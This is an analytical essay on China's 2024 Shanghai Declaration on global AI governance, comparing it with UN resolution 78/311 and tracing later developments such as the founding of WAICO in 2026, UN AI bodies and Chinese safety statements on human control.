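The resolution has far stronger state support than the declaration, which has no named state supporters. 环球网 reports that 143 UN members co-sponsored the resolution, and New Atlas' *World AI Conference* (2024) notes that the United States was one of them. By co-sponsoring, a government publicly backs a text, which goes further than staying silent while the Assembly adopts it by consensus. New Atlas blurred the difference in support by covering both documents under a headline saying that the "USA and China agree humanity must come first", although the United States had agreed only to the resolution.

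Support on this scale affected the content. Resolution 78/311 mentions human rights repeatedly and asks governments to remove barriers facing women, people with disabilities and Indigenous peoples. The phrase "human rights" does not appear in the declaration, which did not need such broad agreement, or in the English text of the Initiative. Fu said China had "actively taken on board" other members' reasonable suggestions, but without China's first draft we can't tell which passages those members suggested. The resolution at least shows that Beijing will accept human rights language in an AI text when it wants broad agreement.

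The declaration and the resolution also describe the UN's role differently. Fu said China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. The resolution gives the UN a "central and coordinating role" in international development cooperation, which is narrower. The declaration calls the UN the "main channel", which is closer to what Fu described. China did not need other governments' approval to include that phrase in its own document, so the phrase is not evidence that they agree with it.

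### Possible reasons for the changes

The Chinese accounts don't explain why the declaration differs from the Initiative, so the reasons here are inferences. A change of policy is the least likely reason. At the same conference, vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu attacked exclusive alliances, and days later the People's Daily condemned "exclusive blocs". Fu told reporters on 1 July that the military side of AI was very important and that China broadly supported a plan for a UN resolution on it. The Initiative also remained in use. The Chinese government's *Contribution by China* (2025), a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, reproduced its text. In the Chinese foreign ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), the official Sun Xiaobo still described China's work as implementing the Initiative.

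The audience probably explains the milder tone. WAIC was trying to attract foreign companies, and Xinhua quoted the chief executive of Synopsys, an American maker of chip-design software, praising global cooperation at the event. Such a guest would have found it awkward to welcome a text that denounced American sanctions. Relations between the American and Chinese governments had also improved slightly. They held their first official talks on AI in May 2024, and each had supported the other's UN resolution.

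Chinese officials can still make the complaint themselves when a text is mildly worded. On the day the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, Fu criticised a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI and chips, and said such measures did not foster the inclusive business environment the resolution calls for. Xinhua's commentators used the declaration's phrase "avoid technical barriers" in much the same way. Beijing may find a general phrase that Americans can accept, or at least ignore, more useful than an accusation they would reject.

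Shanghai's role as issuer only partly explains the differences. Official sources told China Daily that the declaration was part of the city's effort to become a "highland of AI", which fits the new clauses on industry and training. A city government also has no authority over the armed forces or sanctions, but it has none over the UN either, and the declaration takes a position on the UN. The list of industries doesn't look especially local, since Shanghai has factories and a huge port but hardly any mines.

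Cai points out that China has a separate position paper on military AI, which might have made a clause in the Shanghai Declaration unnecessary. However, that paper dates from 2021, and China still put a military clause in its 2023 Initiative. The American and Chinese UN resolutions are a better precedent for the omission, because both left out military AI and passed by consensus.

The change from "institution" to "mechanism" is the hardest to explain. It may have been a way to avoid arguing about a new UN body while the UN's advisory group on AI was still preparing its final report. Nothing published in 2024 supports reading it as an early sign of WAICO, the organisation China founded outside the UN in 2026.

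## How it was received and what became of its proposals

Chinese state media praised the declaration mainly as a sign of the country's influence. China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) listed it among the conference's achievements, in the same sentence as the business deals. Global Times' *Premier Li calls for global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2024) had a headline about China's "power, openness".

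The declaration drew little response abroad, and no foreign government appears to have endorsed it or commented on it publicly. CGTN (2024), China's English-language state broadcaster, reported during the conference that France was willing to work with China on AI risks, but France had already said so in a joint statement with China two months earlier, so this wasn't a reaction to the declaration. Concordia AI's review of 2024 has one sentence on the declaration, about hacking and terrorists. *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025), a briefing published by the National University of Singapore, describes the declaration and the 2023 Initiative as ways for China to promote inclusive cooperation through its own platforms.

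Two longer assessments appeared in East Asia Forum, an Australian policy journal. In the favourable one, Cai argued that China's AI documents form a coherent whole, with general principles in some and specific policies in others. She also argued that texts like the declaration reduce the fragmentation of global rules because they don't restrict cooperation to members. Anyone may respond to the declaration, but it offers nothing to join, and an open invitation reduces fragmentation only if others accept it.

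Cai conceded that China was about ten months behind the United States in fundamental advances in areas such as large language models. She also acknowledged that China's partnerships abroad were mostly about research and products, and that it lacked platforms for putting its proposals into practice.

Roberts, a researcher at Oxford and the British defence think tank RUSI, was more critical. He wrote that the declaration "carries little significance" in isolation and matters only as part of a wider Chinese effort to shape AI governance.

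### Roberts's argument and the replies to it

Roberts mainly argues that China was reacting to events more than showing strength. He starts by saying that Western governments had led most of the early work on AI principles in bodies such as UNESCO, the OECD and the G7, sometimes intending to keep China out. This is convincing for the OECD and the G7, since China belongs to neither, but less so for UNESCO, because China is a member and joined the others in adopting its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

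Roberts argues that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, alarmed Chinese officials, who saw a threat to political stability. He argues that it also made AI governance a priority for world leaders. On his account, by early 2023 China feared the new technology and faced a new round of diplomacy that might exclude it. The timing only partly supports this, because China's position papers on military AI and AI ethics both came out before ChatGPT. ChatGPT's release may explain why Xi took up the subject in 2023, but many of China's positions were older. Britain's summit at Bletchley Park was also a response to ChatGPT, as Roberts suggests, so China was hardly unusual in reacting to it.

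Roberts then contrasts China's inclusive language with its actions, which he thinks consisted largely of building partnerships against Western dominance through BRICS and the G77. China pursued several such partnerships in the weeks after the declaration. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* describes a China-BRICS centre for AI cooperation launched on 19 July 2024, a digital forum with more than 40 African countries ten days later, and an agreement in August to set up an AI working group with Russia.

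But China was also working with Western governments. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration and co-sponsored the American resolution at the UN. In November 2024, after Roberts wrote, China and the United States agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI. The G77, with more than 130 members, is also a poor example of an exclusive club.

Roberts's best evidence is that China refused to sign an international agreement at the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, the successor to the Bletchley summit. He cautiously suggests that this could show reluctance to engage with initiatives led by neither China nor the UN. The Chinese company Zhipu AI did sign a separate set of safety commitments at Seoul, along with 15 other companies, but this is only a partial reply because Zhipu can't commit the Chinese government. A stronger reply is that China signed the British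 text at Bletchley, so Western leadership alone was not enough to stop it from signing.

Roberts's last objection is to the UN itself. He accepts that it is legitimate, but thinks it is too gridlocked, and AI too technical and too general in its uses, for it to deal with many of the pressing problems. He wants China and the West to cooperate in a variety of institutions instead. Cai sees the UN's worldwide membership as the best available remedy for fragmentation. They disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. The UN can give every country a voice, which matters most to Cai, but it has no laboratory for testing frontier models and no power to stop companies from releasing them.

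### Training and help for poorer countries

China acted fastest on the proposal to help developing countries. From 3 to 6 September 2024, it held a seminar with the UN in Shanghai on AI capacity building. Representatives of nearly 40 countries came for lectures, discussions and site visits, according to CGTN's *China pledges support for AI development and global cooperation*. A four-day seminar can introduce officials to the subject and to each other, but it can't do much for a country that lacks engineers or data centres.

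At the UN on 23 September, foreign minister Wang Yi announced a broader plan, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. It covers joint research, exchange programmes, public understanding of AI and the development of data resources. Concordia AI notes that it also supports joint risk assessments and compatible assessment systems, so the plan includes some safety work as well as development aid.

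In December 2024 China created a "Group of Friends" at the UN to promote capacity building. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, Basu (2026) describes a group of 80 countries and UN entities co-chaired by China and Zambia. Basu credits the group with proposing the UN capacity-building resolution, but the General Assembly adopted that resolution five months before the date Concordia AI gives for the group's creation. Concordia AI also found few public details of the group's plans.

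Basu agrees that this help offers poorer countries real opportunities, but he worries that Beijing will keep control of the technology. He gives the example of a Chinese language model that censors material on the right to protest wherever people use it. In a country where protest is legal and popular, such a chatbot would conflict with the declaration's clause on respecting local values. The risk is smaller with open models, which local developers can retrain if they have the skills and computing power.

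### From a "mechanism" to an organisation in Shanghai

The declaration called for a global governance mechanism but did not describe one. At the next WAIC, on 26 July 2025, China released a more specific document, the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Li Qiang also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the conference, which became WAICO. Concordia AI found the early announcement of the organisation short on detail. The announcement gave three broad goals, on innovation, the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinated governance, and described Shanghai as only the tentative headquarters. Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other countries to help design the organisation.

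Many observers saw the proposal as a move against the United States, which had published its own AI plan a few days earlier. The Star's *China prepares to unseat US in fight for AI market* (2025) reported that most of the foreign officials listening to Li came from developing countries. George Chen, an analyst quoted by Macao News, thought China wanted to "stick to the multilateral approach" while the United States built its own camp.

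The proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization took almost a year to become a treaty. In June 2026, China was still preparing for the launch, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, which made Basu's claim in May that developing countries had not backed Beijing's new institutions out of date. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries. Lingua Sinica notes that no major Western economy joined.

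More governments signed two weeks later. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, which brings the total to 37. China's planning agency put the number of founding members at 38 on 3 November, according to IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026).

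The published descriptions of the agreement give little detail about WAICO's powers. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and global governance. The official statement from WAIC 2026 adds that it will respect national sovereignty, be open to all countries and help those in the Global South to develop, use and govern AI. Neither account mentions binding rules, inspections of AI companies, voting rules or a budget. On this evidence WAICO will be closer to a development agency than a regulator, although members could expand its role later.

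The agreement establishing WAICO was probably not yet in force in early November 2026. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was the first country to do so and that work to get the organisation running was continuing, according to 澎湃新闻. Treaties of this kind usually need several ratifications to take effect, but the official summaries don't give the number required here.

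In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short commentaries from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO a bid to compete with the United States and to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organisations had little success, but she thinks this offer is more attractive than most because many countries can't afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules they had no part in writing. She wanted to see a broader range of signatories before calling it a success. Nine more have joined since the first signing, but judging by the eight whose names are public, the group still largely lacks rich Western countries.

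Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, writes in the same collection that China's offer is likely to carry weight in countries without leading AI laboratories, which means most of the world. She doubts, however, that Beijing would put its promises of diversity above its own political preferences. She thinks it would be unlikely, for example, to support Taiwan's locally trained language model. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* calls China's efforts to shape AI norms "largely self-serving". That may well be true, but a government that gets cheap training and computing power from WAICO may not care much about China's motives.

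### The UN as "main channel"

The UN General Assembly has created two AI bodies since the declaration, both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of experts who assess research on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where governments and others discuss policy. China supported both in its 2025 Action Plan and again at WAIC 2026, but it was one supporter among many, and the ideas came from the UN's own negotiations and advisory work.

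The UN's agreement to create the two bodies partly answers Roberts's complaint about gridlock. But neither body can make binding rules, so his doubt about whether the UN can handle the hardest problems remains.

Basu expects China to use WAICO alongside the UN, first reaching agreement among WAICO's members and then coordinating their positions in New York. This would be ordinary diplomacy, similar to what the EU does. But much of the bargaining would then take place in Shanghai, which would weaken the UN's claim to be the main channel even if the final votes were held at the UN.

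American policy is a bigger obstacle. The United States co-sponsored China's UN resolution in July 2024, but in the autumn of 2025 Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, told the Security Council that his government would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the American delegation promoted the worldwide use of American chips and AI, according to Basu.

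Many of the leading AI companies are American, so a UN process that Washington rejects can do little about the most powerful systems. The United States has not refused all talks. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, wrote in July 2026 that a bilateral AI dialogue with China was "still taking shape". But it would leave out the developing countries whose voice the declaration was meant to strengthen.

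### Safety and human control

Later Chinese texts filled some of the declaration's gaps on safety, which included frontier AI and loss of control. The first, a national framework, came within ten weeks, in September 2024. It listed as risks the misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the chance that AI might become uncontrollable. Concordia AI found that the framework's technical measures mostly didn't address these risks. The 2025 Action Plan called for emergency response, shared platforms for safety testing and an international system for exchanging information about threats.

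The official statement from WAIC 2026 went further in what it asked of companies. *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), which Jiemian published in full, calls on leading AI companies to develop the technology prudently, put guardrails on large language models and deploy frontier models safely. It also says that AI should always remain "under human control". For AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, it calls for clear limits on what they may decide and ways to trace what they do.

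These clauses are more demanding than anything in the declaration's safety chapter, but they leave companies a lot of freedom. The statement doesn't define a frontier model or a sufficient guardrail, and it names nobody to check compliance. The clause on frontier models starts from threats to banks, power grids and telephone networks, so it may be aimed more at cyberattacks than at an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

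Xi Jinping did mention that second danger in his speech at the opening on 17 July 2026, using the term 失控, or "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, says it was his first known reference to this risk for AI in particular. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, includes the speech among its evidence.

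Arcesati is more cautious. She does not think the speech proves that China's leaders share many AI safety researchers' worry that a system could pursue goals its makers never intended. An essay published a day earlier in the Communist Party's main theory journal suggested a wider meaning of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. Lu sees a real but modest shift, which she attributes to progress in Chinese AI, because dangers that seemed remote when Chinese models were far behind are harder to dismiss now that the models are close to the frontier. She adds that China still concentrates on how people use AI models and imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

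### Why the declaration gets little of the credit

Officials usually connect these later steps to documents other than the declaration. The Foreign Ministry called the September 2024 seminar a follow-up to the UN resolution. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and India, formally backed the same resolution at its 2025 summit, according to Digital Watch's *SCO Tianjin Summit puts tech, AI, and digital governance high*. Concordia AI describes the September 2024 safety framework as part of implementing the 2023 Initiative, and Lingua Sinica traces WAICO's "people-centered approach" to the Initiative. The 2026 chair's statement calls for countries to keep implementing the UN resolution but doesn't mention the declaration, which the same conference had produced two years earlier.

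The wording of the 2026 statement is more mixed. Its promise of lasting human control is closer to the Initiative, but its clauses on jobs and the "orderly flow" of data are closer to the declaration. Jobs and data had become common subjects by 2026, so this overlap is weak evidence that the declaration influenced the statement.

Even where the declaration helped, officials also have good reasons to cite the Initiative, which is associated with Xi, or the resolution, which has far wider support. A missing citation therefore doesn't prove that nobody used the declaration. But WAICO, the most substantial result so far, is closer to the "institution" that China mentioned in 2023 than to the looser "mechanism" of 2024, and China could have proposed it without the declaration.

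The declaration more plausibly shaped the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) itself. China has published a new text on global AI governance at every WAIC since 2024, and the 2025 and 2026 texts are both more detailed than the declaration.
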